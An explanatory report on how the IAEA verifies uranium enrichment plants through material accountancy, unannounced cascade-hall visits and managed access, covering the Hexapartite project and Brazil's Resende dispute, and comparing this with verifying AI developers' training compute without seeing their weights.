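# Verifying enrichment plants and AI developers by measurement instead of by seeing their technology

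## What inspectors must establish and what operators keep secret

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, to confirm that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every member state except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors start from a declaration, in which a state or a plant's operator formally reports what the plant holds and makes, and test whether it is true.

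Uranium enrichment plants make fuel for power stations, but the same machines could make material for a weapon. Operators have good reasons not to let anyone study the machines, so inspectors rely largely on measuring the uranium that goes in, the uranium that comes out, and the traces it leaves on surfaces. Governments and researchers discussing limits on advanced artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because they would need to check what a developer does with its computers without acquiring the developer's technology.

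### How a plant enriches uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so on its own. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Enrichment means raising that share, and the word also refers to the share itself. The main threshold in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) is 20% uranium-235. Uranium below it is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at or above it is highly enriched uranium (HEU).

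The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them using the difference in their mass, which is only 1.27% according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. A conversion plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The enrichment plant then feeds the gas into centrifuges. An inspector can treat each centrifuge as a box that takes in gas and puts out two streams, one slightly richer and one slightly poorer. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many of them into a cascade, passing the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. An inspector can treat the whole plant as a box too, with uranium entering as feed and leaving as either enriched product or depleted tails.

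The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium. If F, P and T are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then two balances must hold, apart from small losses:

F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

Eliminating T gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product: F/P = (x_P − x_T)/(x_F − x_T). *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren, 2026) uses the ordinary commercial case of natural feed at 0.7%, product at 5% and tails at 0.3%. Each kilogram of product then requires 11.75 kilograms of feed. That feed contains about 82 grams of uranium-235, of which 50 leave in the product and 32 in the tails. An inspector who can weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment as it enters and leaves the plant can check this balance without knowing anything about the equipment inside.

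The balances determine how much uranium a plant needs, but not how much sorting it has to do. The separative work unit (SWU) measures this sorting. Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines it as the standard measure of the effort required to separate uranium isotopes. One SWU equals one kilogram of separative work, although separative work cannot be weighed. The unit is useful for verification because the SWU needed for a given amount of product depend only on the enrichment of the feed, product and tails, not on the make of the machine.

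In Holdren's example, each kilogram of 5% product takes 7.29 SWU, but the figure depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. The World Nuclear Association gives 7.9 SWU with tails at 0.25%, and 8.9 SWU at 0.20%, where the plant needs about a kilogram less feed. Operators trade uranium against work in this way as prices change, so two operators with plants of equal capacity can honestly report quite different flows. For scale, Holdren puts the yearly needs of one large power reactor at about 146,000 SWU, and the World Nuclear Association put world capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU.

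Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Holdren calculates that producing a kilogram of uranium at 93%, the level usually associated with weapons, takes about 202 SWU if the plant starts from natural uranium. If it starts from reactor fuel at 5%, 71% of that work has already been done. By the time the enrichment reaches 5%, more than nine-tenths of the original mass has been removed as tails, so the plant has far less material left to sort. A stock of ordinary reactor fuel is therefore considerably closer to weapons material than the percentages suggest.

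Sources differ a little on how easily a commercial plant could enrich uranium to weapons grade. The World Nuclear Association remarks in passing that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed for it. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009), a survey from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states that the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium (HEU) for weapons. A purpose-built plant would presumably be more efficient, but safeguards are based on Laughter's view, and the IAEA requires its inspectors to be able to detect HEU production in a declared commercial plant.

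### What inspectors must rule out

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three things that inspectors must detect in time and deter by the risk of detection.

The most serious violation is enriching uranium above the declared maximum, especially to produce highly enriched uranium (HEU). The total mass of uranium in the accounts could still look right, so inspectors have to measure the enrichment itself or find traces of material that should not exist in the plant. They also look for changes to the pipework, which is one reason they have negotiated a limited right to enter the cascade halls.

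An operator could instead keep to the normal enrichment level but make more LEU than it declares, by bringing in unrecorded uranium and taking the product away. This is hard to catch by bookkeeping, because the records omit both the extra feed and the extra product and so still balance. Inspectors could detect it by finding undeclared cylinders, or more separative work than the declared output requires. The extra LEU is still far from weapons material, but a small hidden plant elsewhere could use it as feed and would have less than a third of the separative work left to do.

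The simplest offence is diversion, the removal of declared natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium from the plant. The plant's records then show more uranium than the inspector can measure, and the difference appears as "material unaccounted for" unless the operator has falsified a measurement to hide it.

Each of these goals needs a quantity, since no measurement can exclude the loss of a single gram. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which one must assume somebody could build a nuclear explosive. For HEU, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. For uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium. These are planning figures that allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with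 critical masses.

Inspectors must also detect diversion in time. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) sets out the goals for an enrichment plant, which are to detect the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in LEU, natural or depleted uranium within a year, and the production and diversion of 25 kilograms in HEU within a month. The deadline is shorter for HEU because a state could turn it into weapon components faster. The IAEA currently estimates that this would take one to three weeks for pure HEU compounds, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20%. Since those goals were written down, the IAEA has moved from a standard approach for each type of plant to separate plans for each state, but the significant quantities of 75 and 25 kilograms have stayed the same.

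According to the World Nuclear Association, a standard cylinder for shipping enriched product holds 1.54 tonnes of uranium. At 5% enrichment, that includes 77 kilograms of uranium-235, just over one significant quantity, so an inspector who loses track of one full cylinder has missed the goal. A large reactor's yearly fuel, roughly 20 tonnes of LEU in Holdren's example, contains about thirteen significant quantities.

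### What the operator of a plant protects

Inspectors could probably answer many of these questions faster by studying the machines. But operators generally keep secret the design and materials of the rotor that spins inside each centrifuge, the separative work one machine performs in a year, and the layout of the cascades.

Enrichment operators keep their technology secret partly for commercial reasons. Only three producers, Orano, Rosatom and Urenco, run large plants for the world market, and a competitor would gain a great deal from a close look at any of these plants. Article 5 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns through its work.

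The other motive is to stop the technology from spreading. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He went on holiday to Pakistan in 1975 and never came back. Pat Upson, a Urenco executive, later acknowledged in a letter to the trade press that many people attributed Pakistan's centrifuge programme to information Khan had taken, but stressed that Khan had never worked for Urenco directly. The three founding governments protect Urenco's technology, as Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, and the company does not share it even with countries that host its plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, asks its members for restraint in any transfer of enrichment plants or know-how, and rules out recipients that do not fully comply with the Non-Proliferation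 Treaty.

These motives call for different remedies. A promise of confidentiality helps protect a trade secret, because a leak mainly hurts the company, and the company can judge whether the promise is good enough. It does much less to prevent the spread of centrifuges, since one person with the right knowledge may be enough to spread them, and the damage affects everybody. The inspectorate also has reason to limit what it learns, because a leak through its staff would contribute to the spread it exists to prevent. The IAEA therefore advises operators to hand over as little commercially sensitive design information as possible. How much they should disclose was contentious from the start. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) found that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a model approach for centrifuge plants by more than a decade.

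### The same problem in an AI data centre

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips working at once. During inference, the same kinds of chip run the finished model to compute an answer to a user's request. Both training and inference can be measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

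Computing operations are roughly comparable to separative work in enrichment, because one can count either without knowing the design. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how parties might check each other's claims about the most capable models, favours starting with computing power because it is physical, large installations are hard to hide, and a few companies control most of it. The Board adds that the computation used to train frontier models roughly doubled every six months over a decade. The comparison with enrichment is limited because physics fixes the separative work in a kilogram of 5% uranium, but no law fixes the number of operations needed for a given ability, and better algorithms keep lowering that number.

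An agreement could restrict the size of training runs, what models are able to do, such as giving expert help with weapons, or what people use them for, in the military or elsewhere. A limit on training runs could be a threshold counted in operations, and the Board's references include a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a treaty with a worldwide cap. Computation relates most directly to the size of training runs, because two models trained with equal computation can differ in ability, and people can use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

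An AI developer protects its weights, code, training data and algorithms (the methods that make training work well). Like a centrifuge operator, it wants to guard trade secrets and keep the technology from rival states and criminal groups. Weights are more sensitive than centrifuge drawings because they are the finished model, which a thief needs only chips to run, whereas someone with stolen drawings still has to build a plant. The developer also still has the original after a theft, so an inspector cannot look for missing weights as they would for missing uranium.

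Looking inside an AI model would also tell an inspector less than looking inside a cascade hall. The Board judges that current techniques for understanding how frontier models work internally are inadequate for reliable verification by other parties. The developer would have to hand over its most valuable secret, the model's weights, and the inspector would still get only a partial answer. With a complete copy, the inspector could run and test the model but could not read its capabilities directly from the weights.

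Measurements can also reveal secrets. If an inspector establishes how much separative work a plant performs in a year and counts its centrifuges on another visit, each fact may be harmless by itself. But dividing the first by the second gives the output per machine, which the operator wanted to keep secret. In Holdren's reactor example, 146,000 SWU from about 2,900 machines is about 50 SWU each. The Board describes a similar "transparency-security tradeoff" for AI, in which even basic facts about where chips are and how much they can compute may reveal other strategically valuable information. Any measurement used in place of seeing the technology therefore has to be judged by what it proves, how accurately it does so, and what else the inspector learns from it.

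## Agreeing how much of a centrifuge plant inspectors may see

In the late 1970s, an IAEA safeguards agreement covered Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, but nobody had settled how far inside the plant inspectors could go. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official says the operator refused inspectors' request to enter, and an uproar followed. According to the official, inspectors could work outside, but from there they could not rule out diversion or enrichment above the declared level.

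Inspectors can weigh cylinders in a storage yard, and the balance of feed, product and tails will expose many diversions. But an operator could connect a small cylinder of its own to the pipes inside a closed cascade hall, and the uranium in it would never pass through the yard.

Governments disagreed about the purpose of safeguards as well as about secrecy. The United States wanted inspectors to look for undeclared material and activities, while West Germany and Japan disputed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required this. Inspectors who only have to account for declared uranium have little reason to enter a cascade hall once they have done so, but the hall is the obvious place to look if they must also check for undeclared production.

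### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The countries that owned centrifuge technology began discussing the problem in 1979. They set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 and studied the question for two and a half years, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. The six countries were Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

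The three Urenco governments tried to negotiate as a bloc and often failed. Walker, working from released British, German and American documents, found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo, against their partners' positions. Walker accepts that the partnership probably slowed an agreement for Almelo, but argues that the result was still better than a separate Dutch deal, partly because joint ownership of the technology discourages proliferation.

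The negotiators never resolved their dispute about undeclared activities, but they agreed on specific measures, including some that made little sense unless inspectors were looking for undeclared production.

### Entering the hall or measuring from outside

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution to the project, shows how much the negotiators hoped instruments could do. It works through the inspection choices for a centrifuge plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant was to have eight process buildings with 48 cascades in each. The feed and withdrawal stations, where operators connect cylinders to the process, were to be elsewhere, so an inspector who found such a station in a process building would have reason to be suspicious.

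Their analysis began with what an inspector could learn only by going inside. Someone making HEU would have to alter the equipment, run it, draw off the product and store it, and an inspector in the building might notice any of these steps. Someone making excess LEU would run the machines exactly as declared, so a visit would help only if the inspector came across undeclared cylinders or altered equipment. Entry therefore matters most for detecting HEU. Gordon and colleagues also considered this the most important task, because the other materials cannot go directly into a weapon.

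They then combined different radiation detectors with different positions and handlers. A detector could stand among the centrifuges, in the service areas at the ends of the building, on the overhead cranes, on the roof or behind openings in the wall. Inspectors could install and carry the detectors themselves or leave some of this work to the plant's staff. Of 290 combinations, 84 looked feasible, and the team condensed these into ten strategies. The table groups the strategies by how often inspectors would have to enter.

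| Strategy considered by Gordon and colleagues | Estimated entry by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable detectors among the cascades or on the crane | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed detectors and also carry portable ones | Quarterly |
| Inspectors install fixed detectors among the cascades or on the crane | Quarterly to annually |
| Detectors stand on the roof or behind openings in the wall | Little or none in routine use |
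| Plant staff install or carry the detectors, and inspectors check them remotely | Little or none in routine use |

Fixed detectors needed fewer visits than portable ones, but no strategy removed the need for access. The team noted that even when a strategy required little or no routine entry, inspectors might have to go in at other times to confirm that the assumptions behind the measurements still held. For example, a detector on the roof is of little use if the operator has put shielding under it.

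The team also considered having one of the operator's employees carry a camera around the hall on the inspector's instructions, or push a cart that measured its route by counting the turns of its wheels. They rejected both ideas because the operator would control the equipment throughout and could misrepresent where it was or what it was measuring. The same problem arises when an AI developer runs an inspector's tests on its own computers. The team kept versions that used encrypted location devices or fixed cameras, but stressed that nobody had yet shown any of the ten strategies to be effective or feasible.

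Inspectors already carried portable detectors around fuel factories, so a short visit by a person with an instrument was the least experimental choice. In early 1983 the project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access", or LFUA, combined with inspections outside the cascade halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* gives three reasons: the approach met the IAEA's objectives efficiently, minimized the risk of revealing sensitive information, and could apply equally to all technology holders.

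Operators had a commercial interest in equal treatment. The treaty did not oblige Britain or the United States, as nuclear-weapon states, to accept these inspections. A Dutch, German or Japanese operator would have been reluctant to open its halls while its competitors kept theirs closed. Both countries promised to apply the same approach to their own centrifuge plants.

### How an unannounced visit works

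Most of the bargaining takes place long before an inspector arrives. For each plant, the IAEA, the national authorities and the operator negotiate a document called a facility attachment. The IAEA usually writes the first draft from model attachments for similar plants. The final text can specify which instruments inspectors will use and how often, what samples they will collect and where they may place cameras.

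Durst and colleagues describe the practice in 2009. Inspectors made between 4 and 14 LFUA visits a year to a plant, at times the state could not predict. They notified the national authorities and typically asked to be in the cascade hall within two hours. Two hours is long enough for the operator to arrange escorts and cover sensitive displays, but probably too short to rebuild altered pipework and clean up. Some countries did not permit visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so a dishonest operator could predict some of the times when no inspector would come.

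Inside, inspectors may follow fixed routes, which the operator lays out to show the pipework but hide the sensitive equipment. They look for undeclared feed or withdrawal equipment, extra valves, reconnected cascades, and pipes that leave the cascade area without appearing on the drawings. They may also check the gas in the pipes with an enrichment monitor and wipe surfaces to collect dust. The IAEA's criteria also let them take gas samples from the cascades, but operators seldom agree.

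Inspectors compare the cascade hall with albums of reference photographs to see whether it has changed since their last visit. The albums stay on site in a locked enclosure because they would be valuable to anyone trying to copy the plant. Both the IAEA and the national authorities seal the enclosure, so neither side can open it unnoticed. National authorities and operators generally do not allow surveillance cameras in the hall.

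The IAEA's design guidance also limits curtains and covers to places where the operator cannot protect a secret by keeping inspectors away. Durst and colleagues advise designers to shield the displays of process instruments, which could reveal the centrifuges' operating conditions. The rotors need no curtain because each one spins inside a closed casing.

The number of visits limits what LFUA can achieve alone. The IAEA's deadline for detecting HEU production is one month. If visits fell at random, the chance of at least one in any month would be about 28% at four visits a year and 69% at fourteen. Inspectors also come for monthly inspections outside the cascade halls, or for several short-notice ones a year. A visit after the deadline may still find altered pipes or traces of HEU. But according to the IAEA's guidance, some plants could now turn LEU into HEU faster than safeguards planners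 had assumed, so the interval between visits matters more than it did in 1983.

### Why inspectors trace the pipes

An unannounced visit is useful only if the inspector knows what the hall should look like. The IAEA establishes this through design information verification, in which inspectors compare the plant with the drawings and descriptions the operator supplied through its government.

A 1992 decision by the IAEA's Board of Governors requires a state to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Inspectors may visit the site before the concrete is poured, and may return every month or quarter during construction. Once the plant is running, the IAEA re-examines the information at least once a year. The operator has to describe the plant's purpose, capacity and general layout, and the route uranium takes through it. Durst and colleagues stress that inspectors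 do not need the internal design of the rotors, the bearings or the scoops that draw gas out of the machine.

Inspectors can do without these details because an operator can switch from making fuel to making weapons material without changing the machines. Normally, many cascades run in parallel, each enriching natural uranium to reactor grade. The operator could instead connect the product pipe of one cascade to the feed pipe of the next. The second cascade would then start with uranium at perhaps 5%, with most of the work of reaching weapons grade already done. Several cascades connected this way could produce HEU with the same centrifuges. The rotors would look the same, but an inspector who followed the pipes could see the new connection.

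The pipes therefore have to be easy to follow. Designers can run the main ones overhead in plain view, or below the floor under removable hatches, and label or colour them by contents. Someone could add or remove uranium at any valve or flange (a joint where a pipe can be opened), so the IAEA prefers as few as possible. A pipe that has to cross a closed space should have no valves there, and a sensor can alert the IAEA if anyone opens the access panel. Durst and colleagues also advise against basements or hidden rooms next to the cascade hall, because inspectors would wonder what they were for.

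Tracing pipes would not reveal an operator who left every pipe in place but took cylinders of enriched product back to the feed station and ran them through again. Inspectors have to catch that by tracking cylinders and measuring enrichment.

The check also reveals more than the pipework. Inspectors must be able to walk the full length of a hall to confirm its size, and as they do so they can roughly estimate how many machines it holds, which is one of the two figures needed to calculate the output per machine. Newer tools make such disclosures harder to avoid. By 2009, inspectors in some plants were using a laser scanner that makes a three-dimensional image of a room, against which any later change would show. The scanner also recorded fine details of the equipment, so the operator and the IAEA had to control the images as strictly as the photographs.

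### Managed access to the rest of the site

LFUA covers cascade halls that a state has declared. After inspectors discovered in the early 1990s that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2005) reproduces the version that took effect in April 2004 for the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states, including Germany and the Netherlands.

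Under this protocol inspectors may ask to see any place on a nuclear site, and certain places elsewhere, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice in writing, with reasons. If they are already on the site for an inspection or a design check, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. They come during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and the state may send escorts as long as the escorts do not delay the inspectors.

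In return, Article 7 lets the state ask for "managed access". The state and the IAEA then agree on restrictions that protect commercial secrets, keep information useful for proliferation from spreading, or maintain safety and security. These restrictions may let an operator hide a machine, for example, but they must not stop the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

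The protocol does not define "credible assurance", so the two sides have to work it out case by case. According to Durst and colleagues, if an operator conceals too much, the IAEA may fail to meet its objective and take the matter to the national authorities and its Board. It usually makes a second visit once the parties have clarified the limits. Durst and colleagues also say that operators must declare in advance where they will want managed access. The protocol only says that a state may do so, but an operator that first mentions a secret when inspectors arrive can expect a dispute.

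These rules bind only states that have accepted them. In June 2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force and 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Brazil, which enriches uranium, was one of the 47.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

The best-known dispute over how much of a plant an operator may hide from inspectors took place in 2004 at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The state-owned company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil was preparing to enrich uranium there with centrifuges that the Brazilian navy had developed. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind them.

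Brazil argued that its engineers had developed an original design at great expense and that a close look at it would help competitors. It said inspectors could verify the plant by checking the uranium that went in and came out. Brazil could also point out that its constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities. It could add that the plant would be checked by the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries had set up to inspect each other.

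Critics worried most that Iran, whose enrichment programme the IAEA was then investigating, could demand any concession that Brazil received. Some also suspected that the screens hid signs of foreign technology rather than a Brazilian invention. Brazil's armed forces had run a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, so outsiders were less willing to take Brazil's word than they would have been to take that of Japan or the Netherlands.

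In November 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden but inspectors would get a better view of the pipes, valves and connections around them. This is close to the IAEA's own guidance, under which inspectors need to see the pipework but not the rotors. Brazil still hid more than most operators, who let inspectors see the outer casings. The size and number of the casings give some indication of what the machines can do.

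When the centrifuges are behind a screen, inspectors can still weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment of the feed, product and tails, and follow the pipes between the cascades and the stations where cylinders are attached. They cannot see whether anyone has attached something to a machine behind the screen. Their confidence therefore depends on seeing every pipe that crosses the screen and having other ways to notice if someone carries uranium out by hand.

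The settlement has lasted, and Brazil's enrichment plants still have their own inspection procedures. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA in these procedures, and the second part of the course took place at Resende.

### A retired plant for testing equipment

Inspectors have few opportunities to experiment in a working plant. Their time in the cascade hall is short, the operator's safety staff must approve each instrument, and adding equipment after construction is difficult and expensive. A method can therefore seem promising in theory for years without anyone trying it among real cascades, as happened with the 1981 strategies.

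A new centre at Urenco's Capenhurst site in England should make this easier. Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) describes a place to develop and test verification equipment and train its users. The company is building it with the IAEA and the governments of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*, it occupies a decommissioned gas centrifuge plant, so trainees can practise in a hall built for centrifuges without interrupting production.

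Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, unveiled a plaque there in August 2024, and Urenco expected the centre to be fully operational in 2025. In late 2026 it was still unclear from public announcements whether the centre had met that date.

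## Balancing the uranium that enters and leaves

An inspector walking through a cascade hall may notice altered pipes but cannot see whether uranium is missing. The IAEA checks for missing uranium through material accountancy. The operator keeps records of every batch of uranium, and inspectors measure enough of it themselves to decide whether to trust those records.

### Measuring what crosses a boundary

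The first step is to divide the plant into material balance areas. According to the IAEA's glossary, it must be possible to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of an area, and how much is inside it when necessary. An enrichment plant may have one area for receiving and shipping cylinders, another for the stations and cascades, and others for laboratories and waste. This division helps inspectors narrow down where a discrepancy arose.

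The boundaries can also protect commercially sensitive information. A state may ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves such information, and inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that step.

Uranium arrives as UF6 in steel cylinders. The operator weighs each cylinder, subtracts its empty weight, and calculates the mass of uranium, which is about 68% of the mass of UF6. The result should match the sender's figure within the errors of the two measurements. Inspectors often use the operator's scales, which are the most accurate available, and test them with standard weights kept under seal. They also have to allow for the residue left in an emptied cylinder and for changes in its recorded empty weight after recertification.

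Inspectors need both the weight of a cylinder's contents and their enrichment, and weight can be measured more accurately. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) put the random uncertainty of a weight at 0.05% in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, a Los Alamos paper. Measuring gamma rays through the cylinder wall gives a quick estimate of enrichment, with a random uncertainty of about 4% for enriched product. Laboratory analysis of a sample reduces this to 0.1%, provided the operator has mixed the contents well enough for the sample to represent them. Inspectors can then seal the cylinder and, on later visits, check the seal instead of repeating the measurements.

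### Material unaccounted for

Once a year the operator takes a physical inventory of everything in the plant, and inspectors verify it. The centrifuges keep running because stopping them would be uneconomic. Inspectors may watch the operator replace the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations with verified ones, so the cylinders that were in use can be weighed.

The operator has to estimate how much gas is inside the centrifuges, but the amount is small. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) considers a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of SWU a year. On the paper's round-number assumptions, the centrifuges and surrounding pipes would hold about 1.6 tonnes of uranium, while more than 5,000 tonnes would pass through the plant in a year.

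With the inventory complete, the operator and the inspectors can calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors balance the uranium entering and leaving the plant once for total uranium and again for uranium-235. The second balance is necessary because an operator who replaced enriched uranium with the same weight of depleted uranium would leave the first unchanged.

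MUF should be zero in a store of sealed items, but it rarely is in an enrichment plant, even if everybody is honest, because every term in the equation has measurement errors. It can also be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained uranium. Inspectors therefore check whether the MUF is larger than the errors can explain. They combine the errors into a standard deviation, σ, and typically investigate if the MUF is more than two or three σ from zero. If the operator is honest, the MUF would be within two σ of zero about 95% of the time and within three about 99.7%.

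### Why large plants are hard to balance

Suppose a plant of 4,000 tonnes of SWU a year turns natural uranium into product at 4.5%, leaving tails at 0.25%. Each kilogram of product then takes 9.22 kilograms of feed and 6.87 SWU, which gives these yearly flows:

| Stream | Uranium (tonnes) | Enrichment | Uranium-235 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 5,367 | 0.711% | 38.2 |
| Product | 582 | 4.5% | 26.2 |
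| Tails | 4,785 | 0.25% | 12.0 |

The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.2% for closing the balance of an enrichment plant, a figure from the 1970s based on operating experience. For the roughly 38 tonnes of uranium-235 in the feed, one standard deviation is about 76 kilograms. A significant quantity of LEU contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so the amount that inspectors are supposed to detect is no larger than the ordinary error in the balance.

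If an operator removed 75 kilograms over the year without falsifying the records, the expected MUF would rise by about one σ. Inspectors who investigate only when MUF exceeds two σ would have about a 16% chance of noticing, and with a limit of three σ, about 2%. They could lower the limit to one σ, but then an honest operator would exceed it about one year in three.

The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. Boyer and colleagues calculated σ for three capacities, using slightly different enrichments:

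| Capacity (tonnes SWU a year) | σ (kg of uranium-235) | σ (significant quantities) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 | 79 | 1.1 |
| 9,000 | 236 | 3.2 |

In the smallest plant, one significant quantity is almost six σ and would stand out. In the largest, an operator could lose three significant quantities and still be within the normal error. This difference comes only from the plants' flow, since the measurements are equally good in all three.

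This weakness matters mainly when someone removes uranium a little at a time. A full product cylinder at 4.5% contains about 69 kilograms of uranium-235. That is less than one σ in the 4,000-tonne plant, but an inspector can find that the cylinder is missing by counting cylinders. A yearly balance is also of little use against HEU production, which inspectors are supposed to detect within a month.

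Closing the balance more often would help somewhat. The example plant handles about 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 a month. If σ were still 0.2% of the amount handled, it would be only 6 kilograms for a monthly balance. The sudden loss of a significant quantity would then be obvious, but a steady loss of 6 kilograms a month would not be, even though it would add up to nearly a significant quantity in a year.

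### Bias, chance and residue in the pipes

Random measurement errors vary from one measurement to the next and tend to average out, while systematic errors shift every result in the same direction. If each feed cylinder holds roughly eight tonnes of uranium, as Boyer and colleagues assume, the example plant would empty about 670 cylinders a year. A random weighing error of 0.05% on each cylinder would add up to less than a kilogram of uranium-235 over the year, while a systematic error of the same size would add up to 19 kilograms.

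Some systematic errors cancel, as when the same scale weighs everything and reads slightly high, overstating the feed by about as much as the product and tails combined. Errors in measuring enrichment are less likely to cancel. Boyer and colleagues allow a systematic uncertainty of 0.5% in laboratory analysis of tails, which would be about 60 kilograms of uranium-235 in the example plant. Inspectors therefore have to measure the tails carefully, even though the operator may regard them as waste.

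Residue in the equipment, called hold-up, is another source of bias. UF6 reacts with moisture in any air that leaks in and leaves solid deposits in low points and crevices. New pipes also take up some uranium when their surfaces first react with the gas. The operator must declare the hold-up but usually has to estimate it from a model, which is less certain than weighing a cylinder. If the estimate is too low, the plant will seem to lose uranium year after year. Some of the missing uranium may turn up when workers clean the equipment, and some only when they dismantle the plant.

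Inspectors look for such patterns by adding up the MUF over several years. If the errors are random and independent from year to year, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of years, while the total from a constant loss grows in proportion to the number of years. In the example plant, after nine years σ would be about 229 kilograms, while a loss of 75 kilograms a year would add up to 675 kilograms, almost three times as much. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation, but nine years is much too long when the goal is to detect a loss within one year.

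A trend may mean that somebody is removing uranium, that a scale is slightly wrong, or that residue is building up. Inspectors can test the scale with standard weights, have a laboratory analyse reference samples, and ask for better measurements of the hold-up. If the trend persists after they correct for measurement errors and residue, diversion becomes more plausible.

### A third balance, for separative work

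Undeclared feed and product may not show up in either uranium balance, so at some plants the IAEA also compares the declared flows with how much separative work the plant was designed to do.

The calculation gives each stream a value per kilogram, which depends only on its enrichment x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

If P, T and F are again the masses of product, tails and feed, the separative work is:

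SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

In the example, V is 2.78 for product, 5.96 for tails and 4.87 for feed, which gives the 6.87 SWU per kilogram of product. If the operator declared only 500 tonnes of product instead of 582, the declared work would be about 3,440 tonnes of SWU. That would leave 560 unexplained, enough for about 80 tonnes of undeclared product.

A gap could have an innocent explanation, since centrifuges fail and operators may idle cascades when orders are low. The comparison is also coarse. A 2% error in the inspector's capacity figure would correspond to nearly 12 tonnes of product, or seven significant quantities. Inspectors can therefore use the SWU balance as a reason to ask about a large gap, but not to rule out a small one.

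### Choosing which cylinders to check

An operator who falsifies the records can make the MUF zero. To detect this, inspectors have to measure cylinders themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. They cannot measure every cylinder, so they choose some at random.

Suppose there are N cylinders, of which d are false, and inspectors accept a probability b of missing all the false ones. The number they must check is approximately:

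n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

The IAEA sets d to the number of cylinders an operator would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity. If a yard holds 60 full product cylinders, each with 69 kilograms of uranium-235, emptying one would yield slightly less than a significant quantity, so d is 2. For a 50% chance of detection, the formula gives 17.6, so inspectors check 18. The exact chance that they miss both empty cylinders is (42/60) × (41/59), or 49%. For a 90% chance of detection, they would have to check 42.

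If the operator instead took a tenth of the contents of each cylinder, it would have to falsify eleven of them. Four random checks would then have an even chance of including at least one of the eleven. But a quick gamma measurement might not reveal that a tenth was missing. Inspection plans therefore combine many rough measurements, which catch empty or substituted cylinders, with a few accurate ones to detect small shortfalls.

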